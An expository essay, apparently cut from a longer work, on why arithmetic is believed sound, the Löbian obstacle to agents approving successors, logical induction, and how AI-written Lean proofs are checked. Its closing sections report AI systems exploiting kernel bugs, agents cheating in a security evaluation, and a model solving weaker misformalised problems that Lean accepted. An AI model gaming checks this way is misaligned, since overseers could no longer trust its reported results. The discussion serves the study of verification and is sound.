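| Unifying power | Repeated consistency statements prove every true universal sentence | Turing's proof hides the answer in the description |
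| Reflection | Accepting PA commits people to Con(PA) | The thesis is in dispute |

The fourth reason is the weakest. Cheng acknowledges that Turing's theorem depends on how one names the stages, but suggests that natural names would be enough. Walsh considers this only a hope, because nobody can define a natural name exactly. The second reason is also not enough by itself, since an inconsistent theory proves a translation of every theorem of every other theory.

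The first reason is much better. Anyone who uses PA to reason about numbers can also use it to reason about finite strings of symbols, including proofs. If she accepts ¬Con(PA) in the same sense, she believes there is an actual proof of 0 = 1 from axioms she also accepts. She can avoid this only by letting "number" include nonstandard numbers, and then she is no longer talking about the proofs people could write down. Cheng grants that this will not persuade a radical pluralist who denies that the ordinary numbers have any special status. Such a pluralist can call every consistent theory legitimate without claiming to know which theories are consistent.

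### Where the reasons run out

The main reason to believe that PA is sound, then, is that people understand what its axioms are about. They take the axioms to describe the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and see that the axioms are true of those numbers and that the rules preserve truth. This reasoning supports all the soundness principles at once, and each new theory in the progression, so it does not need a stronger theory at every step. Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out, because it uses a concept of truth that PA lacks. But the reasoning is only as reliable as the understanding behind it, and Frege also thought that he understood his axioms, which turned out to be inconsistent.

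Another option is to prove the soundness of PA in a different theory, such as ZFC, which easily proves that the natural numbers exist and satisfy PA's axioms. But then one must ask why ZFC is sound. ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent, but each further answer requires another theory that is usually harder to believe. Proofs alone never end this regress, so people must eventually accept a theory for some other reason.

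In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA without simply moving to a stronger theory. His proof uses induction along the ordinals up to ε₀, the limit of ω, $\omega^\omega$, $\omega^{\omega^\omega}$ and so on. The rest of the proof uses only finite reasoning that nearly everyone accepts and that is too weak to prove all the theorems of PA. The doubt about PA then becomes a doubt about whether the ordinals below ε₀ are well-ordered, which people usually settle by thinking about what these ordinals are. How the ordering is described also matters. Walsh reports that Georg Kreisel showed how to prove the consistency of any reasonable theory by induction along a contrived description of ω. As in Turing's theorem, we could not know that this ordering is well-ordered without already knowing the answer.

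A soundness proof can still be useful to someone who does not need convincing. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, finds the arguments for the implicit commitment thesis unpersuasive and suggests that soundness proofs explain why soundness principles are true rather than justify them. On this view, the proof in ZFC that PA is sound is informative even if ZFC is less certain than PA, just as a physical theory can explain a familiar fact that is more certain than the theory.

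Induction from success ends the regress because it does not appeal to another theory. Mathematicians have used PA for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and at least one determined attempt to refute it has failed. But this record mainly supports consistency. If PA is consistent, PA + ¬Con(PA) could be used for just as long without a contradiction and still be unsound. Existential soundness is also harder to test than consistency, because no finite computation can refute it.

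This limits what people can conclude from a large cardinal axiom that they believe to be consistent but not true. Many of the pluralists whom Kant interviewed are in this position. They can accept every universal sentence of arithmetic that the axiom proves. But if the axiom proves that a certain search ends, they need a further reason to believe that the search ends.

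## Reasoners that assess their own soundness

Someone who believes that PA is sound can rely on her understanding of the numbers, which involves a concept of truth that PA lacks. A machine that acts only on what it can prove in one fixed theory can rely only on that theory. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that such a machine cannot even approve a faster copy of itself. Much of the later work on this problem replaces proof with probability.

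### Why an agent cannot approve its own successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goal, which would approve similar agents in turn, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor. The simplest candidate is an agent that has a goal G, reasons in a theory T, and takes an action only if T proves that the action will achieve G. Such an agent might consider building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but runs on a faster computer.

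- The agent can read the successor's program, so T proves that whenever the successor takes an action, *T proves that* the action will achieve G.
- To approve the successor, the agent needs T to prove that whenever the successor takes an action, the action will achieve G.
- These statements differ only in the words "T proves that", and removing them takes a soundness principle for T.

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. The agent could therefore approve the successor only if it could already prove, for each action the successor might take, that the action would achieve G. But the successor was meant to work out things that the first agent had not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

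The obstacle arises even if the second machine only proves theorems. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may take a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but it cannot infer A. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it can already conclude that the check will succeed. A machine working alone can face the same problem if it finds a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A is too long to write down. Considering only short proofs doesn't help, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

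### Trust that runs out

One stopgap is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be PA plus the uniform soundness schema for PA, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the uniform schema for T₁.

| Agent | Reasons in | Strongest of these theories it can approve for a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | PA |
| Third | PA | None |

The second agent takes an action only if T₁ proves that the action will achieve G, and the first agent can prove this. T₂ has an axiom stating that, for every action, if T₁ proves that the action will achieve G, then it will. So the first agent approves the second, and the second approves the third in the same way. The first agent doesn't have to check the third separately, because building it is one of the second agent's actions.

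The third agent cannot approve a successor that reasons in PA, because PA does not prove its own soundness. PA does prove the soundness of each of its fragments with finitely many axioms, so the third agent could approve a successor that reasons in one of these fragments, but that successor would be weaker again.

Each generation can also prove less than the one before, even though the machines are supposed to improve. For example, the second agent can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but the third cannot. If a plan's safety depended on that theorem, the third agent would have to reject a plan that the second would have accepted.

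Starting with a stronger theory can lengthen the chain of successors, but the chain still ends. An agent could begin with a theory that combines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, but its successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, which leaves only n more steps down to PA. Extending the series to larger ordinals does not prevent this, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

### Changing what counts as permission

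Weaver's assistant problem has a simple partial solution. The designers can let the machine act on a proof that A is provable, just as it would act on a proof of A. Weaver gives two cases where this is not enough:

- The machine proves "A is true or A is provable". Either alternative would permit the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either of them separately.
- The machine needs "every number has property A", and it proves "for every n, T proves A(n)".

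No consistent theory T containing PA can allow the missing inference in the second case. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can show that every A(n) is provable in T, because a finite calculation establishes A(n) if n does not code such a proof, and if n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T allowed the inference from this to "A(n) is true for every n", it would prove its own consistency.

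Weaver's own repair adds a new word, "assertible", intended to mean that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The axioms state that every true sentence is assertible, and that if A(n) is assertible for every n, so is "A(n) for every n". They do not state that every assertible sentence is true, and the logic does not assume that every sentence containing "assertible" is either true or false. Another axiom states that the other axioms are assertible. The resulting theory proves, by induction on the length of proofs, that all its own theorems are assertible. If the machine may act whenever it proves that A is assertible, it can handle both cases above.

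This permits the machine to act but not to conclude that A is true. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. But if the original theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but unsound, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The arrangement's safety therefore depends on the original theory being sound, which the designers have to judge for themselves.

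### Successors without end

Approving an independent successor is harder than trusting an assistant, because the agent has to vouch for every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by letting the second machine think but not act. Similarly, a machine that modifies itself would be allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its program. This works, but it does not allow for independent successors.

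Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". His own construction shares this feature and shows how such a sequence is possible.

In Weaver's version, the first agent may act if it proves that the action makes G assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that G will be achieved. The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions, the third needs κ₃, and the axioms include κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever. The first agent can prove that if the second acts, then the theory proves that G will be assertible κ₂ times over. Anything the theory proves is assertible, which adds one more repetition and gives κ₁. So the first agent approves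 the second, and by the same argument every later agent approves the next.

No ordinary natural number can keep decreasing by 1 forever. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and any finite number of the equations can be satisfied. For the first hundred, for example, κ₁ could be 100, κ₂ could be 99 and so on. A structure that satisfies all the equations at once must contain nonstandard numbers. Weaver thinks something like this is probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

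Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about descending sequences of theories supports him. Suppose each theory in an infinite sequence proves that the next is sound for their class of statements about sets of numbers. If the first theory were sound for that class, every later one would be too, and the theorem rules out such a sequence. So the first theory must be unsound. At least for this kind of soundness, an agent can have an infinite sequence of approved successors only if its own theory proves something false.

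### Approximate knowledge of one's own probabilities

People rarely demand a proof before they trust a colleague, so a reasoner that uses probabilities might trust itself more easily than one that relies on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But a reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly still runs into a version of the liar paradox. Let P(A) be the probability it assigns to A, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) is less than ½".

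If P(L) were less than ½, the reasoner would be certain of this, and therefore of L, so P(L) would be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(L) were ½ or more, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore that L is false, so P(L) would be 0, which is also a contradiction.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities is slightly imprecise. They require only that if P(A) lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. P(L) must then be exactly ½. The reasoner is certain that P(L) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower range around ½, but it need not know whether P(L) is less than ½. It gives that statement probability ½, which is also the right probability for L. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that organised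 the workshops behind much of this research, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem about defining truth.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable probabilities exist. For any assignment P that obeys the laws of probability, there is at least one assignment Q that is certain of the required approximate facts about P, and the average of any two such Qs is another. Under conditions like these, the theorem gives an assignment P that is one of its own Qs, and so is certain of the required facts about itself. As the paper acknowledges, this proves that such an assignment exists without showing how to compute it.

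The reasoner gives probability ½ to the claim that P(L) is less than ½, yet for every n it is certain that P(L) is greater than ½ − 1/n. No ordinary number satisfies all of these conditions. So half of the reasoner's probability still goes to structures in which P(L) is a nonstandard number, less than ½ by an infinitely small amount. The reasoner knows its probabilities to any finite accuracy, but it is partly mistaken about their exact values.

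### Prices for mathematical sentences

Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented a computable method. The laws of probability require certainty about every logical consequence of what one already believes, so they don't help someone who is still trying to find those consequences. The paper gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeyed the laws perfectly would have to be equally sure of both. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the method more briefly, calls it a partial solution.

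Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 is a price of 70 cents. Each day, the reasoner sets prices and must buy or sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

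A trader is a strategy for buying and selling in this market. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 4.

| After day | Spent | Net worth if the sentence is true | Net worth if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 2 | $1.00 | +$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 3 | $1.50 | +$1.50 | −$1.50 |
| 4 | $2.00 | +$2.00 | Ruled out |
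| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | Ruled out |

The trader never risks more than $1.50, but its gains have no limit. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, given the theorems proved so far, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. An efficient trader computes each day's strategy in polynomial time, and a logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

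Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and that shares cost 20 cents for A and 30 cents for B. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10, whichever sentence is true. A trader that could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market. A logical inductor's prices must therefore be consistent with the logical relations between independent sentences as well as provable ones.

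A sentence equivalent to "my price today is less than 50 cents" could cause the same trouble as L. A trader that bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would always profit. The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring the amount it buys to change continuously with the price. Any trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must then do neither at some price in between. The continuity requirement also lets Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor. They combine the efficient traders into one, adding more each day, and set prices that this combined trader cannot profit from. The construction is computable and works for any computable source of theorems.

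Many good properties follow from the condition that no efficient trader can exploit the market. For example, each sentence's price must settle to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could make 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so every theorem has a price of $1 and every refutable sentence has a price of $0.

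Market prices must also reflect patterns among theorems before the source proves them. If an efficient method produces a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof will not appear until much later. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced theorems and profit as each is proved.

### What the market expects about consistency

This result gives a reasoner some confidence in its own theory. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a sequence of sentences whose nth member is "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols". If PA is consistent, each sentence is true, and PA proves it by checking every string up to that length. The proof may be too long for anyone to write, but the sentence is short. So for large enough n, a logical inductor that learns the theorems of PA gives the nth sentence a price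 close to $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues state this as a theorem about trust in consistency.

"Logical Induction" also proves a similar theorem about stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove for each particular length that ZFC has no contradiction of that length, so a market that sees only theorems of PA also learns to expect no contradiction in ZFC within f(n) symbols. The same is true of ZFC with a supercompact cardinal, if that theory is consistent. This theorem makes precise the confidence people gain when they search for a contradiction and do not find one.

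But the theorem applies to every consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms, including unsound ones such as PA + ¬Con(PA). So this kind of learning, like a long record of use, detects consistency but not soundness.

Unlike the prices of its finite instances, the price of the full sentence Con(PA) has a limit below $1 if PA is consistent. If the price of ¬Con(PA) fell towards $0, a trader with $1 could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. PA never rules out ¬Con(PA), so each share might still pay $1, and the trader's highest possible net worth would grow without limit. The price of ¬Con(PA) must therefore stay above some positive amount. Similarly, the price of Con(PA) stays above $0 if PA does not refute it, but the theorem does not determine where between $0 and $1 it settles.

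Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim should approach certainty as it sees more instances of the claim. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this and also have probabilities that are coherent in the limit. The lingering doubt about Con(PA) therefore results from computability and coherence in the limit, two properties that are hard to give up.

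This doubt differs from a person's doubt about PA. A person should be at least as confident in Con(PA) as in the truth of PA's axioms, but the market's price for each axiom approaches $1 while its price for Con(PA) does not. This is because the prices cover every structure that satisfies PA, including the nonstandard ones in which Con(PA) is false. A price of $1 means that a sentence holds in all these structures, and the market cannot restrict its prices to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The designers could add Con(PA) to the market's source of theorems, but then the limiting price of Con(PA + Con(PA)) would be less than $1.

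### No useful deadline

All these results are about what happens eventually. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set every price on day 23 to 0, because changing finitely many days cannot give any trader unlimited profits. So the definition guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor and that the algorithm is impractical.

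No cleverer construction could provide a general deadline. Suppose we could compute, for every sentence, a day from which its price stays within 10 cents of its limit. Then a method could check the price on that day and output "yes" if it was above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every theorem of PA and "no" for every sentence that PA refutes. Now take a sentence S equivalent to "the method outputs 'no' for S". If the method outputs "no" for S, PA proves that it does and so proves S, which means the output should have been "yes". If it outputs "yes", PA refutes S, and the output should have been "no". Both cases are contradictory, so the deadlines cannot be computed.

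A high price for the consistency of some large cardinal axiom would therefore mean little unless we also knew that the market had run long enough for that sentence, and no general test can determine this.

### Trusting one's later judgement

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its own later prices. Conditional on its price for A being above p on some later day, its current price for A is at least about p. Its current price also approaches its own estimate of the later one, so it doesn't expect the price to move in a particular direction.

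The word "about" is essential. Let A be the sentence "on that later day, the price of A will be less than 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, A is false, so on that assumption its current price should be 0. The theorem avoids this case by using a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one, so that a later price just above p counts only partly. As before, the guarantee holds in the limit, along a series of sentences that an efficient method can produce.

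In one respect, a logical inductor has the self-trust that the Löbian agent lacked. It can more or less accept "if I come to believe A, then A is probably true", while T cannot prove "if T proves A, then A". But the inductor is trusting the same calculation after it has run for longer, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent had to approve a separate successor that might take dangerous actions. A logical inductor does not choose actions at all.

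### How evidence for an axiom could move a price

A reasoner of this kind can easily take account of Gödel's verifiable consequences. Suppose a market learns the theorems of ZFC, and a new axiom implies some sentence S. The axiom costs 20 cents and S costs 50. If ZFC then proves S, then by Bayes's theorem the axiom's price should rise to 0.20/0.50, or 40 cents. If S had cost 95 cents, the axiom's price would rise only to about 21 cents. Surprising consequences therefore count for more, as Martin thought when he tested determinacy on sets of Turing degrees. A logical inductor need not make this adjustment on any particular day, but its limiting prices must respect all the logical relations involved.

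Fruitfulness also lowers an axiom's starting price. An axiom that implies ten unrelated results, each priced at 50 cents, should start at no more than about a tenth of a cent, since it is true only if all ten are. If ZFC goes on to prove all ten, the price can rise about a thousandfold. On this account, a fruitful axiom has passed many tests that it was likely to fail.

Like the tests themselves, the calculation does not help choose between axioms that both imply the statement being tested. Suppose two incompatible axioms cost 20 cents and 10 cents, and both imply S. When ZFC proves S, their prices rise to 40 and 20 cents, so the first is still exactly twice as likely as the second. V = L and the existence of a measurable cardinal could both gain in this way from every arithmetical theorem they share.

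Agreement between incompatible theories has a more definite effect, since it sets a minimum price for what they both imply. The proper forcing axiom and the existence of an ω₁-dense ideal on ω₁ contradict each other, and each implies determinacy in L(ℝ). If their limiting prices are 20 and 10 cents, the limiting price of determinacy must be at least 30. If determinacy cost only 25 cents, a trader could buy one share of it and sell one share of each axiom for a total of 30 cents. At most one of the axioms can be true, and if one is, the share of determinacy pays what the trader owes. The trader would make 5 cents without risk and could repeat the trade.

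This is a precise version of Koellner's overlapping consensus, and it shows that the argument needs the separate axioms to have substantial prices already. The price of determinacy must be at least the sum of their prices, but the market's rules do not determine those prices. Someone who gives each of two axioms a tenth of a cent need only give determinacy a fifth of a cent. An equivalence adds even less, since it only requires two prices to be equal. If determinacy and the matching inner models had cost 30 and 60 cents before anyone proved them equivalent, their prices would have to become equal, but the proof would not determine the shared price.

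A trader could also make hidden use of a measurable cardinal by assuming that one exists, quickly working out what follows about Borel games, and buying shares in those sentences before they are proved in ZFC. If the trader keeps making money, the market has to adjust its prices for similar sentences. But a proof from ZFC can settle a bet on the measurable cardinal itself only by refuting its existence.

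The theorems' main omission is that they do not make the market's price for an independent axiom approach the axiom's truth value, even if it has one. They describe how to predict what a given theory will prove and how to keep other beliefs consistent with those predictions. They also guarantee that the price of an axiom consistent with the market's theory does not approach zero. The minimum price depends partly on how complicated the axiom is to state, so simplicity plays some part.

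### Agents that choose and trust

An agent that builds successors has to decide what to do as well as what to believe. Demski explained in *Seeking Collaborators* (November 2024) that self-trust is the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications, because an agent that trusts its later self has no reason to change it. Demski and colleagues call the earlier agent the trustor and the later one the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it would not prefer to modify the trustee when given the chance.

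Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent picks the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. One version chooses a complete policy, a response to everything the agent might observe, in a single calculation. The other chooses each response separately when it is needed.

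The proof of the first version takes a few lines. It assumes that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equivalent that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation and no trust is involved. They cite what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that a trustor should not have to predict exactly what the trustee will do.

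The second version respects this principle but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, although pressing green both times would earn more. An agent with this problem has a good reason to modify itself.

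Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent expects no such problem, and argue roughly as follows:

- Modifying itself now to force a certain later response is worth the same as not modifying itself and happening to give that response later.
- This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later response.
- The agent expects its later self to do at least as well as this best combination requires.
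- So leaving itself alone is at least as good as modifying itself.

The agent does not have to know what its later response will be, but the third step is still a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also requires that each modification change only one response and be certain to work.

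The assumption in the third step plays the role that soundness played for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent. An agent that uses probabilities may be able to hold this assumption without contradiction, although a consistent theory cannot contain the matching assumption about its own proofs. That is progress, but the theorem doesn't explain why the agent would be right to hold the assumption. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest that Christiano's scheme could make this consistent, though no real agent could compute the scheme.

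Logical induction seems a natural replacement because it is computable, but it has several problems. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. The agent also has to consider everything it might come to believe, but a logical inductor cannot assign probabilities to its own possible states of belief, because a sentence that lists all its current prices is much longer than any sentence it has yet priced. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that would deal with this second problem.

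Researchers have known about these difficulties for years. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists a 2018 post called *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*. In 2023 Martín Soto and Demski added conditions that allow a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues say this version is not very good and did not lead to a theorem about trust. In March 2025 they could only conjecture that some further conditions would be enough.

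Adopting a new axiom is a kind of self-modification. A mathematician who moves from ZFC to ZFC with a measurable cardinal will accept proofs she would previously have rejected. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent could approve such a change only if its current theory already proved that everything it needed from the stronger theory was true. Demski and colleagues' theorem does not cover the change, because a new axiom could affect any number of later responses. A logical inductor can work out what to believe assuming the axiom is true, and the result is again a logical inductor. But it has no rule for when to stop treating the axiom as an assumption and start relying on it.

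## What AI mathematicians now rely on

Logical inductors are too slow to use, so in practice AI systems that prove theorems depend on an outside check. Nobody can read all 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The reason to believe it is that a much shorter program accepted it. Anyone, human or machine, who believes the theorem for this reason relies on that program, on Lean's logic and on the formal statement.

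### From a statement to an accepted proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking an AI-written proof involves these steps:

- A person or an AI writes the formal statement, using definitions from a library such as Mathlib.
- The AI writes the proof, usually as a series of commands.
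- Lean expands the commands into a proof term, which is in a very simple language and may be enormous.
- The kernel, a small program, works out the term's type from fixed rules. It accepts the proof if this type matches the statement.
- A separate command lists the axioms that the proof uses.

An AI's mistakes do no harm if Lean's kernel rejects the faulty terms they produce. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration that used Lean, calls the kernel Lean's smallest and most trusted part. Proofs in Mathlib normally use at most three axioms: a form of choice, one that makes equivalent statements equal, and one that lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and any gap the author has left appears there as an extra axiom.

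### Lean assumes more than ZFC

Lean's types belong to an infinite sequence of universes, each a member of the next. In his 2019 thesis, Carneiro interpreted these universes in set theory as stages $V_\kappa$, where κ is an inaccessible cardinal. Let ZFC⁺ be ZFC plus, for each natural number n, an axiom stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro explained on Lean's forum in 2021 that he had proved that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC⁺ is.

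For each n, Lean proves that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. So it proves Con(ZFC), and a Lean-checked theorem about numbers may depend on more than the standard axioms. The list of axioms Lean gives for a theorem does not show this. For Carneiro's proof that ZF is consistent, Lean listed no axioms, because the one assumption was a hypothesis of the theorem. The strength needed for the proof came from Lean's universes and its rules for recursion.

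Even theorems that need much weaker axioms are proved in this stronger logic when they are formalised in Lean. Buzzard, who is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, insists that Wiles's proof used no inaccessible cardinals. He acknowledges that the Lean version will use a logic with the strength of inaccessibles, and that removing them later is apparently hard because universes appear throughout the theory. Carneiro has suggested interpreting the higher universes with strong limit cardinals, which ZFC proves to exist, but universes interpreted this way are not closed under some of Lean's basic ways of building types.

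Two theories can have the same consistency strength and still prove different theorems. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) imagine a mathematician who accepts the inaccessible cardinals and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. She knows that Lean's logic is consistent, but consistent theories such as ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) can prove false statements about numbers. In *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, Rute (2025) had asked whether this could happen with Lean.

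Bresolin and Mamino proved that Lean and ZFC⁺ prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. In one direction, they take a model of set theory inside Lean and show that its numbers match Lean's own. They have to choose the model carefully, because Lean can also construct models of ZFC in which Con(ZFC) is false. In the other direction, they use Carneiro's model of Lean inside set theory. Their paper describes the set theory as having infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, but the theorem holds only if this means the separate axioms of ZFC⁺. With a single axiom stating that there are infinitely many, set theory would prove that Lean's logic is consistent, which Lean cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

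### Errors in the logic and in the kernel

Nobody has reported a contradiction in Lean's logic, but Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, disclosed an error in a lemma from his thesis. He had to downgrade two theorems to conjectures, including the claim that a term has essentially only one type. The consistency proof still holds because it can be completed another way. That proof was for an older version of Lean and does not directly cover features that Lean 4 added, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of them.

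A bug in the code of Lean's kernel has let it accept an invalid proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that the proof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker. The kernel had not fully checked certain nested type definitions. According to Lean's release notes of July 28, nanoda had an unrelated bug instead, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

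Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short derivation of a contradiction. The developers pushed a fix one hour after he reported it, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) notes that the derivation used no axioms, so an axiom audit would have found nothing wrong.

AI models helped find at least four other bugs that could make Lean accept a contradiction, according to the release notes of July 22 and September 14:

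| Fixed | Found by | Fault | Which checks escaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | A hostile program running in the same process could mislead the kernel | Comparator, the recommended tool for possibly dishonest proofs |
| September | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Whether the kernel treated two terms as equal depended on earlier comparisons | nanoda |
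| September | The same | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not tell whether a term was a statement | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| September | The same | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |

The September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician was unlikely to trigger one by accident. But an AI that gets credit for accepted proofs could find and exploit bugs in the kernel. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, report that most agents in an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 obtained their answers by cheating.

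One remedy is to run several checkers. If two checkers each accept 1 in 100 false proofs and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1 in 10,000 false proofs. But Lean's kernel and nanoda shared one of the September bugs, so their errors are not fully independent. Even when their bugs are unrelated, several checkers offer limited protection against an author who is looking for those bugs, as Kumar's proof showed.

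Another remedy is to prove that a checker is correct. Lean4Lean is a second checker, written in Lean, that can check all of Mathlib but runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct, and this work exposed a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. In the published version, he acknowledges that the theory behind the proof does not yet fully cover inductive types, which are defined by how their members are built. The Collatz "disproof" exploited a bug in how the kernel handled these types. A complete proof would show that the checker follows Lean's rules, but not that the rules are consistent.

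### Proving the wrong statement

A correct kernel can still accept a proof of a statement other than the one intended. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. Two of its answers exploited conditions missing from the problems as written. One problem allowed a = 0, which made its main equation impose no real condition. Lean accepted both answers, which were correct for the written problems but did not solve the intended ones.

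Khaitan and colleagues checked the formal statements against the originals by having one model translate the Lean back into literal English and another look for differences. This caught two errors in an earlier draft, one of which would have made a hypothesis empty. The second model rated all thirteen final versions faithful, including those of the two flawed problems, because the conditions missing from the Lean were also missing from the original English. Mathlib lacked the geometry needed for some of the harder conjectures, so their Lean proofs take a few geometric facts as hypotheses.

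Jason Rute proposed in May 2025 that a trusted person write the theorem's statement and that a tool confirm that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This stops an AI from substituting an easier theorem, but someone still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. Kang and Kim point out that OpenAI's October catalogue of formal proofs listed its review status as unchecked. The catalogue included a theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

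### Trusting compiled calculations

Some proofs include calculations that would take Lean's kernel too long. Lean can instead run compiled code and accept the result, but then the proof also depends on the compiler and on any libraries the code uses. In November 2025, Geoffrey Irving said that his tests had caught two compiler bugs affecting 64-bit numbers. In September 2026, Lean's developers began requiring a newer version of a standard arithmetic library, because older versions had bugs that could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

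Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an error that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The error was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. The company used the error to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked, although the kernel's own rules were not at fault. The release notes describe a mismatch between the function's logical definition and its behaviour when run. With such a mismatch, the logic can prove one answer while the compiled code returns another, and a proof that relies on both reaches a contradiction.

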